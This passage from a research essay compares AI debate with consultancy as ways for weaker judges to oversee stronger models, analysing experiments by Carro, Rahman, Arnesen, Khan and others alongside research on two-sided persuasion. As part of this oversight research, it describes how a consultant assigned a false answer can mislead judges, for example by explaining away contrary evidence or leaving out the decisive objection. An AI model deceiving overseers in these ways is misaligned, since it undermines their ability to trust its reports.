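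Carro and colleagues published a similar comparison in October 2026, using ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Unlike in Rahman and colleagues' study, each person judged only one case, so nobody's verdict could depend on an earlier debate.

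Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which was not a significant change, although judges became more confident. The difference between these two changes, almost 19 points, may overstate debate's advantage, because the groups started 10 points apart and the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If many of the first answers were guesses, a group that had guessed unluckily would tend to move back toward 50% the second time, whatever it had read in between.

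Comparing only the final answers gives an advantage of 8.9 points. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. By a rough calculation, the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error for groups of that size, so the final scores alone do not establish an advantage.

Other parts of the same study make the result more credible. Carro and colleagues had two more groups read debates and choose again before discussing the question with others. After reading, one group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three debate groups, which had about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That is 10 points higher than the consultancy group's final accuracy, and the starting accuracies for debate and consultancy are now less than 3 points apart. The estimate is still imprecise, mainly because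 so few people had a consultant.

Carro and colleagues also checked whether the effect of a debate carried over to a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The 58.4% is almost the same as the final accuracy in the main debate group, but it was not significantly better than guessing.

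### Recent results with AI judges

AI judges did not benefit as reliably as people did. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same task without assigning them any beliefs:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
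| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues note that most of these models probably knew the relevant facts from their training data, so they had much less to learn from a debate than the human judges did. When the researchers instructed models to hold particular beliefs, half of which were false, starting accuracy fell to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but improved the other models' accuracy little.

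Carro and colleagues conclude that debate did not outperform consultancy for AI judges, but they tested only one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a consultant. When it had no assigned beliefs, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, about as much as after debate. Both procedures made this judge less accurate, so its 2.4-point advantage with debate is a weak reason to prefer debate. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for all four kinds of AI judge they tested on COVID-19 claims, by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

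Elasky and Nakasako tested debate and consultancy on programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, using versions of GPT-5 and Qwen. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judge's verdicts over consultancy. When the judge saw only the proposed answers, without any arguments, its accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. On the programming tasks, judges who saw no arguments did significantly better than judges who saw a debate.

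The same researchers, with Naman Goyal, later got better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes and defends a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. This is looser than a debate with assigned sides, because the critic need not oppose the proposer. The consultancy comparison uses the same proposer without the critic. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore gets a poor score even if most of the solutions are correct.

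Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points for three of five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. One of the three pairs that improved gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without testing it. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, particularly since the pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

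### How the advantage varies with the task, the judge and the arguer

Four comparisons with human judges used consultants with assigned answers and have published accuracy figures for both procedures:

| Experiment | Who argued | Subject | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human debaters | An unread story | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | An unread story | 78% | 80% | −2 |
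| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0% | +10.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unfamiliar science and technology | 57.6% | 48.75% | +8.9 |

The three positive results are close together, even though the experiments were very different. They are also close to the 8-point gap that O'Keefe's average implies between refutational and one-sided messages. But that gap is in how many readers agree, while the experiments measured how often judges were right, so the similarity is no evidence that one predicts the other.

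The type of question matters most when debate is compared with a judge working alone. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the benefit shrinks when the judge can see the text too, and suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from checking arguments better. Finding evidence would still help a supervisor who has no time to read everything, but it is less relevant to one who has all the evidence and cannot follow the reasoning.

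Debate may work best when the debaters are more capable than the judge, but not so much more capable that the judge cannot follow them. Kenton and colleagues' results with AI judges suggest this, as do Carro and colleagues' findings that debate hurt both a small AI judge and one that may have been too similar to the debaters to learn from them. But human judges improved, even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap in ability was largest for them. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they treat the explanation as tentative.

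The skill of the arguers can change whether debate beats consultancy, as it may have done when GPT-4 replaced the students. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. Sidedness experiments are poorly suited to predicting an effect like this, because the difference between two versions of a message is weak evidence of what would happen if the writers became more skilled.

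## One author who mentions objections, or two opponents

Debates and refutational messages both contain objections and answers, but a refutational message has only one author. In the leaflet about the high street, the resident writes the shopkeepers' objection herself and then answers it. If the shopkeepers handed out their own leaflet, readers would probably see different, stronger objections, and the resident could no longer count on having the last word. The most favourable forecast for debate depends on treating it as a refutational message despite this difference.

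### What changes when the other side speaks for itself

A persuader chooses objections with the audience in mind. Before producing their radio programmes, Hovland and his colleagues interviewed soldiers and gave about 200 of them a questionnaire, partly to find out why they expected a long or a short war. According to the account Schramm reprints, they wanted to fit the arguments to what the men already thought and knew. This makes sense, because a persuader may weaken their own case by raising an objection the audience had not considered. An opponent has the opposite incentive. In the vacation example, the passport problem is worth mentioning because the judge has not thought of it.

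An opponent also has no reason to leave out the hardest objection to answer. Someone arguing that the war would be short would probably have brought up Russia first, which the Army's programmes could not discuss.

Hovland and his colleagues acknowledged that their two-sided programme did not give the other side equal time or present its strongest case. The opposing points took up roughly a fifth of the running time. Debaters usually have the same length limit, and each is trying to win.

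An author who mentions an objection can also answer it without facing a reply from an opponent. Suppose the resident says in her leaflet that the car park behind the library is half empty at weekends. The shopkeepers can't respond there, but in a debate they could reply that the car park closes at noon on Saturdays, and she would have to deal with that. Debates have to end, so some statement always goes unanswered. When both debaters write simultaneously, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments, both closing statements go unanswered.

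Whether the audience can ask questions may matter less. In preliminary runs for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting an AI judge ask questions had no significant effect on its accuracy, which is consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings.

| | Two-sided message | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objections | The author | The consultant, unless the judge asks about one | The opponent |
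| How strong the objections are | As strong as the author likes | As strong as the consultant likes | As strong as the opponent can make them |
| How much space they get | Up to the author | Up to the consultant | Usually the same limit for both sides |
| Who answers last | The author | The consultant | Depends on the design |
| Whether the audience can ask questions | No | Usually | In some designs |

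### Two styles of consultant

The columns for the two-sided message and the consultancy are the same except for the judge's questions. In both, a single advocate decides which objections the audience will hear and how to answer them. Comparing two-sided with one-sided messages is therefore most like comparing a consultant who raises and answers objections with one who doesn't, and no condition in these experiments corresponds to a debate.

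This makes it unclear whether a positive result for refutational messages is good or bad news for debate. If consultants become more convincing by answering objections, the effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which consultants benefit. Let $a$ be the share of judges who accept the consultant's answer when it is right, and $b$ the share who accept it when it is wrong. If the two assignments are equally common, then

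$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}.$$

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, $b$ was 40% and consultancy accuracy was 74%, which implies that $a$ was about 88%. Suppose those consultants had rarely dealt with objections, and that doing so would have won over another 8 judges in every hundred, the gap that O'Keefe's average implies for refutational messages. The result would depend on who gained:

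| Who gains 8 points from answering objections | $a$ | $b$ | Consultancy accuracy | Debate advantage, with debate at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 88% | 40% | 74% | 10 points |
| Honest and lying consultants equally | 96% | 48% | 74% | 10 points |
| Only honest consultants | 96% | 40% | 78% | 6 points |
| Only lying consultants | 88% | 48% | 70% | 14 points |

The same finding about messages is therefore compatible with a smaller debate advantage, a larger one or no change. The average for refutational messages can't rule out any of these, because it does not separate persuaders who were right from those who were wrong.

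Either an honest or a lying consultant could gain more from answering objections. An honest consultant should usually have better answers, since the facts support its position. But a lying consultant can also make good use of refutation. If a passage in the story supports the other answer, the consultant can quote it first and explain it away as a character's mistake, before the judge has reason to find it suspicious. It can also answer three weak objections and leave out a fourth that would expose the lie, and a judge who cannot read the story has no way of knowing that the fourth exists.

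Each side in a debate can refute the other, so skill at refutation does not automatically favour either answer. Which answer debate favours depends on whether true answers are easier to defend against an opponent than false ones. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that they are, but comparing two messages by the same author does not test that claim.

### Whether admitting a weakness still earns trust

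Part of the advantage of refutational messages may come from the source's candour, as the discounting hypothesis suggests. But this works only if the source raises the objection voluntarily. If the shopkeepers raise the problem of lost customers, the resident gets no credit for honesty.

Judges in most of the debate experiments also know that each debater is defending an assigned answer. They can therefore infer little about a debater's beliefs from its confidence, and nothing about its character from the fact that they hear the opposing case. A debater can still concede a point, but the judge may suspect that it did so only because the opponent was about to raise it.

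A consultant who admits a weakness gains somewhat more credibility than a debater would, because no opponent was going to point it out. But a judge who knows that half of all consultants defend a false answer has good reason to wonder whether the admission is a tactic. Readers do not usually suspect a health leaflet's author of this.

The loss may not be large, since candour alone did not make messages more credible in O'Keefe's review. But any part of the refutational advantage that depends on candour is unlikely to carry over to debate, so a forecast that includes it will probably be too high.

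### Adding the second case before the replies

Unlike consultancy, debate has a second advocate who argues for the other answer, and the two advocates reply to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested how much each difference contributes. They used QuALITY questions about stories that the judge could not read. The arguers were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Each arguer wrote two speeches, and the judge could not ask questions.

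They compared four procedures, and these were the judge's accuracies:

- Single consultancy (68%): one consultant argues for one answer, which is right half the time.
- Ensembled consultancy (72%): a consultant argues for each answer in a separate session, and the researchers average the judge's two sets of probabilities.
- Double consultancy (75%): the judge reads a separate case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches.
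- Debate (77%): each debater reads the other's opening speech before writing a second one.

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking. This tendency can be strong. Before the extra training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Suppose a consultant for the right answer leaves the judge 80% confident in it, and a consultant for the wrong answer leaves the judge 70% confident in that one. In separate consultancies, the judge is right once and wrong once. If the researchers average the two sessions, the right answer gets

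$$\frac{80\% + 30\%}{2} = 55\%,$$

so the judge chooses it. The judge has not become any better at detecting lies. The weaker of two convincing cases simply loses once there is something to compare it with.

Giving the judge a separate case for each answer accounted for 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. Switching from double consultancy to debate added only 2, and replies may not explain even those, because the debaters had trained against an opponent, while all three forms of consultancy used a model trained to persuade a judge without one. Arnesen and colleagues also tried debates with only one speech from each side, so neither could reply, and the judge was just as accurate as in the longer debates.

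This is awkward for the original argument for debate, which relies on an opponent pointing out the lie. Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations: either the debaters did not refute each other meaningfully, or their refutations did not help the judge. Their example fits the first explanation. Two debaters argue over whether a family in a science-fiction story is travelling to colonize planets or to make money, and their second speeches mostly accuse each other of misinterpreting a quotation. That does not help a judge who can't look up the context. A more capable model might well have made more specific rebuttals, so replies could have contributed little because of this model more than because of debate itself.

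However, the results suggest that an opponent can be useful without replying. Over training, the debaters increased the number of words they quoted from the story by 96%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. The consultants quoted 70% fewer words, although the evidence for that decline was borderline, and the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that repetition and unsupported claims work less well when the judge can compare them with a better-supported case. If so, facing an opponent changes what an advocate learns to write. A message experiment cannot detect this effect because the author of the message never has an opponent.

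### A second speaker who does not disagree

The second speaker's role matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a small test of double consultancy on programming problems. Two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's, and the judge had to say whether each solution was correct. With the stronger of two model pairs, adding the second consultant raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which could easily be chance. With the weaker pair, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638, which was statistically significant.

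These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Arnesen and colleagues. When exactly one of two answers is right, every argument for one is also an argument against the other. But two programs for the same task can both be correct or both be wrong, so two people defending their own programs might never give the judge a reason to reject either. A critic assigned to assess the proposed program did help the judge in the stronger pair.

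In one of the published examples, the task was to construct a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, in which a certain total equalled a requested value. With three points, the total cannot be less than five, but the proposed program accepted a request for a total of three. When the judge saw the program without commentary, it worked through the sample inputs from the problem statement, found the results all correct, and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then made up a test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

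For the three model pairs that benefited from a critic, the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. This is similar to the result with one-speech debates. Engaging with the other side may still matter, because the critic reads the solution before writing its opening and is already responding to it. The later rebuttals seem unnecessary, at least with these models and tasks.

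### When one model argues for both answers

The same model can argue both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had one model explain why a claim was true and why it was false. This resembles double consultancy more than a two-sided message, because the two explanations together do not advocate either answer.

Participants judged claims about facts on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. One group of 16 read a single explanation from ChatGPT, which said whether the claim was true and why. Another group of 16 read the two opposing explanations side by side. Each person judged 20 claims.

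| ChatGPT's single explanation | People who read the single explanation | People who read both explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 73% | −14 |
| Wrong | 35% | 56% | +21 |

Reading both explanations helped people when the single explanation would have misled them, and hurt them when it would have given them the right answer. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how often the single explanation is right. If $p$ is that share, the two approaches are equally good when

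$$87p + 35(1 - p) = 73p + 56(1 - p),$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. ChatGPT's single explanation was right for 78% of the claims, so by this rough calculation, people did about 6 points better with it than with both explanations. If it had been right only half the time, like an assigned consultant, reading both would have been better by 3.5 points.

These figures are imprecise because each group had only 16 people, and the claims ChatGPT got wrong were probably harder for people too. ChatGPT's mistakes were also unintentional, while a consultant on the wrong side is trying to mislead. But the calculation suggests that a second case is especially likely to help in the usual comparison, because the single advisor is made to be wrong half the time.

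Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided. In about 42% of the responses they analysed, people had compared the strength of the two explanations. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side or admitted facts that undermined it. That is a helpful clue, but a debater trying to win would be less likely to provide it.

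The lack of replies was a problem in other cases. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history in wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated this rank, and the one against it gave the correct rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and some participants believed the wrong one. In a debate, the debater arguing for fifth place could have quoted the relevant passage and challenged the other side to do the same.

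Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people who could also chat with the model, an early version of GPT-3.5. Each person answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Before the chat, half of the participants read an argument by the model for each of the two possible answers.

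People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments, and the model alone scored 75%. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues, they were not clearly less accurate on the questions it got right.

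The arguments did not improve people's confidence ratings. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues think this is because people who had not read both arguments tended to trust the model confidently, which works well when the model is right three-quarters of the time but would work badly with a consultant who is wrong half the time.

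Both groups in this experiment could consult an advisor that was free to give its own answer, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of open consultancy with and without an extra pair of arguments. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), calls the pair of arguments a one-turn debate and notes that the researchers did not test debates with several turns.

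The chats also suggest that asking questions can help a judge reach the right answer. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, had worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. So people may benefit more from asking questions than AI judges do, although a consultant committed to a false answer should be harder to catch out than a confused model.

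### When neither answer is right

Standard debate experiments guarantee that exactly one of the two answers is right. Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee in their programming experiments. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution and chose what to argue. The judge, GPT-5-nano, could approve both solutions, one of them or neither. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the same kind of solutions with a separate defence of each, but no exchange between the two.

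When both solutions were wrong, only 11% of the judge's verdicts were right after a debate, against 62% after separate defences. Of all the wrong solutions, the judge approved 90% after a debate, 39% after separate defences and 30% when it saw no arguments. The debates changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave without arguments, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse. The separate defences changed fewer than 5%.

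This is the most striking evidence that an exchange can do harm that two separate cases do not. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That would be correct in a standard debate, but here it leads the judge to approve a wrong solution. This matters for real supervision, because two AI systems may both be wrong.

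But there is now good reason to doubt the size of the effect. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal attribute the high approval rate to faulty instructions and tests in the programming tasks. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs returned ten dates, as the instructions implied. The judge approved both programs, but the test marked them as wrong because it was written to accept only nine dates.

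In a case like this, the experiment scores a sensible verdict as an error and would have scored the rejection of two good programs as correct. Some of the 62% may therefore be rejections that were not really correct. Elasky and Nakasako had repaired some tasks before the first experiment, after finding 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. The later review found problems in 646 of the original 1,140 tasks, so the first repairs probably missed many of them.

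Faulty tests are not a full explanation on their own, because the judge saw the same kinds of task in both conditions and still behaved very differently. The researchers argue that such faults hurt debate more than consultancy, because only debate rewards a critic for exposing a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. They may be right, but the later experiments do not show what would happen to the 11% if all the tests were sound, because they used different tasks and only one proposed solution. For the three model pairs that benefited in those experiments, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution.

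The 11% figure also comes from one pair of models on one set of tasks. Both solutions were correct in 82% of those rounds, so the figure describes a minority of cases. The results were less dramatic across 16 comparisons on programming tasks and puzzles, but debate still did worse than consultancy in 11, about the same in four and better in one.

### Which way this pushes the forecast

Someone could use sidedness research to argue against debate as well as for it, but the argument against would probably be too pessimistic about the usual debate experiment. O'Keefe and Hoeken's average effect across both kinds of two-sided message is almost exactly zero, which might suggest that hearing about the other side makes no difference. But nobody in those message experiments wrote an independent case for the other side, and such a case accounts for most of the gain that Arnesen and colleagues measured.

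The positive average for refutational messages is harder to correct as a forecast for debate, because its errors go in both directions. It leaves out the case an independent opponent would make, which would make it too low, but it may include some credit the author gets for candour, which would make it too high. And since it describes a style of consultant, it could instead be a reason to expect better results from consultancy.

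This difference seems more likely to make message research understate debate's advantage than overstate it, as long as the consultant is wrong half the time. This conclusion is weak because it depends heavily on one experiment with a small model. It also should not be extended to advisors that are usually right, because the results from Si and colleagues suggest that adding a second case can then lose more correct answers than it gains.

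## Why moving an audience is different from making it right

The resident's leaflet succeeds if more readers end up wanting the high street closed, whether or not they are right to want it. Perhaps no fact could settle whether they are right. The studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed also score messages by how far they move people, while debate researchers count how many judges end up choosing the true answer. The two measures rise and fall together when a message argues for the truth, but when it argues for a falsehood, each reader it persuades counts as a success on the first measure and a failure on the second.

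### The truth gap

In the earlier formula for consultancy accuracy, write $p_T$ for the chance that a consultant wins the judge over when arguing for the true answer, and $p_F$ for the chance when arguing for the false one. The formula can then be rearranged as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_T - p_F}{2}.$$

The truth gap, $p_T - p_F$, is how much more often a consultant persuades the judge when arguing for the true answer than when arguing for the false one. Persuasiveness, as message researchers use the term, corresponds to the average of the two rates, $(p_T + p_F)/2$. Suppose consultants persuade 70% of judges on average. If they persuade 90% when right and 50% when wrong, judges are 70% accurate. But if they persuade 70% in both cases, judges are only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

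The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues provides real numbers. Their consultant argued for the correct verdict in 218 sessions and for the incorrect one in 230. The published percentages imply that judges were right in about 183 of the sessions with a correct consultant and 86 of the sessions with an incorrect one. So $p_T$ was about 0.84 and $p_F$, the share who accepted the false verdict, about 0.63. The truth gap was 21 percentage points, and the formula gives

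$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.84 - 0.63}{2} \approx 0.60,$$

in line with the accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report.

Suppose the consultants adopt a style that wins over another five judges in every hundred, whichever verdict they defend. Their chance of persuading a judge rises to 0.89 when they defend the right verdict and 0.68 when they defend the wrong one. The truth gap is still 21 points, and accuracy is still about 60%. But a persuasion researcher would report a gain, because average persuasiveness has risen from about 73% to 78%. That is an $r$ of about .06, not far below O'Keefe's average of .08 for refutational messages.

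Persuasiveness limits accuracy only when it is very high or very low. Consultants who persuade 95% of judges on average cannot have a truth gap above 10 points, because $p_T$ cannot exceed 100%, so their judges are at most 55% accurate. If a consultant always wins, the judge is exactly 50% accurate. For this reason, Khan and colleagues add a point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fit lines to their consultancy results.

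In a debate between equally matched opponents, average persuasiveness cannot change. Whenever the judge accepts one debater's answer, the other debater loses, so they win half the time on average however skilled they are. The truth gap is then $p_T - (1 - p_T)$, or twice the accuracy minus one. Rahman and colleagues' judges were right after 70% of debates, so the truth gap was about 40 points, compared with 21 for consultancy. The debate advantage is half the difference between those two gaps. Forecasting it requires knowing how each procedure affects the truth gap, which can't be worked out from an average effect on persuasiveness.

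### Persuasive consultants and accurate judges

Experiments have differed widely in how much more persuasive consultants were when arguing for the true answer than for a false one. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 74% of sessions with an honest GPT-4 consultant and 87% of sessions with a dishonest one. The dishonest consultant therefore persuaded judges of the false answer in only 13% of its sessions.

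| Consultant | Wins with the true answer | Wins with the false answer | Average persuasiveness | Truth gap | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 44% | 61 points | 80% |
| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 40% | 64% | 48 points | 74% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 73% | 21 points | 60% |

Judges were most accurate in the experiment with the least persuasive consultants. But the experiments differed in other ways, so this does not prove that persuasiveness lowers accuracy. For example, Michael and colleagues' judges could rely on highlighted quotations from the story, while Rahman and colleagues gave their consultants both factual and misleading web pages to cite.

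Michael and colleagues suggest a reason judges did better with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant than with an honest one. A judge who catches the consultant in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, has strong evidence that it is defending a falsehood. An honest consultant can't supply equally strong evidence of its honesty, so the judge is left with some doubt.

Khan and colleagues came closer to isolating persuasiveness because they varied it while keeping the task and the judge the same. As consultants became more persuasive, those defending the wrong answer gained more than those defending the right one. This narrowed the truth gap, so accuracy fell.

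The opposite happened among debaters. Khan and colleagues used the results of debates between different models to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the difference was larger for models that were more persuasive overall. So more persuasive models increased the advantage of the correct answer in debate but reduced it in consultancy, at least when GPT-4-Turbo judged questions about a story it couldn't see.

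Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose evaluating oversight procedures by a close relative of the truth gap. Their agent score difference is

$$\log p_T - \log p_F,$$

where the two values are the probabilities that the judge gives to the advisor's answer when that answer is true and when it is false. If a judge believes a truthful advisor with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. The measure is meant to capture how much an AI system gains by telling the truth.

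They prefer the truth gap to accuracy because accuracy can be high even when the judge can't tell a true answer from a false one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be more than 90% accurate, but would have believed a lie just as readily, so the truth gap would be zero. This problem disappears when experimenters assign the model each answer half the time, because accuracy then depends only on the truth gap.

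Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also ran a small test on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the largest score difference. Consultants who could converse with the judge were consistently persuasive but had a smaller score difference than advisors who made a single argument and took no questions. They also did worse than the judge answering alone. The conversation seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. People may be different, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment often used their questions to expose the model's mistakes.

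### The 1945 programmes scored for accuracy

In the Army's radio experiment, both programmes predicted that the war would last at least two more years after victory in Europe, but Japan surrendered about three months later. The researchers counted it as a success when a soldier lengthened his estimate, even though his new estimate was almost certainly less accurate.

The figures that Schramm reprints can be read either way:

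| Soldiers' starting opinion | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme | More persuasive | Less misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a war of less than two years | 36% | 48% | Two-sided | One-sided |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% | One-sided | Two-sided |

The two-sided programme persuaded the doubters more than the one-sided programme did, and it also worsened their forecasts more. Among men who already agreed, it was less persuasive and worsened forecasts less. The two programmes had almost the same effect on the soldiers as a whole, so neither was clearly more persuasive or clearly worse for accuracy.

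Men who had not finished high school and already agreed with the commentator had a net change of −3% after the two-sided programme. This was the experiment's worst result under the original scoring, but it is the only success after rescoring, because no other group moved toward the truth. However, the group was far too small for a change of 3 points to mean anything.

This case shows only that a message can be more persuasive without making its audience more accurate, and it would be unfair to conclude that two-sided messages mislead people. Nobody listening in April 1945 could have known when the war would end. The atomic bomb was still secret and untested, and the writers took all their material from official releases. A soldier who lengthened his estimate may have reasoned well from the facts he had. If the war had lasted until 1947, the same percentages would have meant that the two-sided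 programme informed doubters better. Debate researchers reduce this difficulty by asking questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

The experiment also provides evidence only about $p_F$, because both programmes argued for a long war, and the truth gap depends on $p_T$ as well. Measuring the gap would have required a second pair of programmes, one-sided and two-sided, arguing for a short war. Most message experiments have the same limitation, because the experimenters choose one position to promote.

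An experiment that Hovland published with Walter Weiss in 1951, which Schramm also reprints, came closer. Students read articles on four topics, and each article had an affirmative and a negative version that used much the same facts. One topic was whether anyone could build a practicable atomic submarine at the time. The US Navy launched one in 1954, so a researcher could in principle check whether the version that turned out to be right had moved students more. But Hovland and Weiss were interested in whether readers trusted the source. They measured movement toward whichever position the article took and did not compare one-sided with two-sided versions.

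### Whether debate helps most when the judge starts out wrong

Debate experiments can test one prediction from sidedness research. Two-sided messages have tended to work best on people who disagree with them, especially people with strong opinions. If debate works the same way, it should help mainly by winning over judges who start out against the true answer and whom a single advisor would fail to convince.

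Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions of each procedure. Their percentages, and those of Carro and colleagues, imply these counts of judges who changed their answers:

| Study and procedure | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
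| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their answers more often after consultancy than after debate (in 164 sessions compared with 117), but debate ended with 45 more correct verdicts. Nearly all of that advantage came from judges who started out right, because 42 fewer of them were talked out of a correct answer in debate. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong.

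Judges gave up 85 correct answers after consultancy, 71 of them in sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong verdict. When such a consultant faced a judge who had started with the right verdict, the judge switched about half the time. In a debate, the judge always hears both sides. This supports the argument by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues that beating this kind of consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than a setup in which the judge hears only the wrong side half the time.

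The same breakdown explains why the two procedures corrected about the same share of wrong judges. When a judge who was wrong met a consultant who was right, the judge ended up right 75% of the time. When the consultant was also wrong, the judge ended up right only 19% of the time. Overall, 46% of wrong judges who met a consultant ended up right, almost the same as for debate. A wrong judge who hears only the case for the truth is the closest match to the doubting soldier who heard the one-sided programme, and for that judge a single advisor did much better than a debate.

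The results by confidence also do not fit the prediction that hearing both sides helps more when people hold their views strongly. Among judges who were wrong and more than 70% confident, 33% ended up right after debate and 42% after consultancy. Among those less than 40% confident, the figures were 62% and 54%. None of these differences was statistically significant. By contrast, judges who were right at the start were less likely to abandon their answer after debate than after consultancy at every level of confidence. The difference was largest among the least confident, 12% of whom abandoned it after debate and 41% after consultancy.

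In Carro and colleagues' results, debate had a similar lead over a consultant whether people's general belief about the topic was true or false. Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate than with a consultant among people with false general beliefs (44% vs 34%) and 12 points higher among those with true ones (70% vs 58%). With only 32 to 48 people in each group, these figures can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The changes in accuracy during debate look more favourable to the prediction, with a rise from 20% to 44% among people with false general beliefs and from 62% to 70% among those with true ones. But comparing final accuracy with a consultant group is fairer, because people who start at 20% have far more mistakes to correct.

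#### Why the groups do not match exactly

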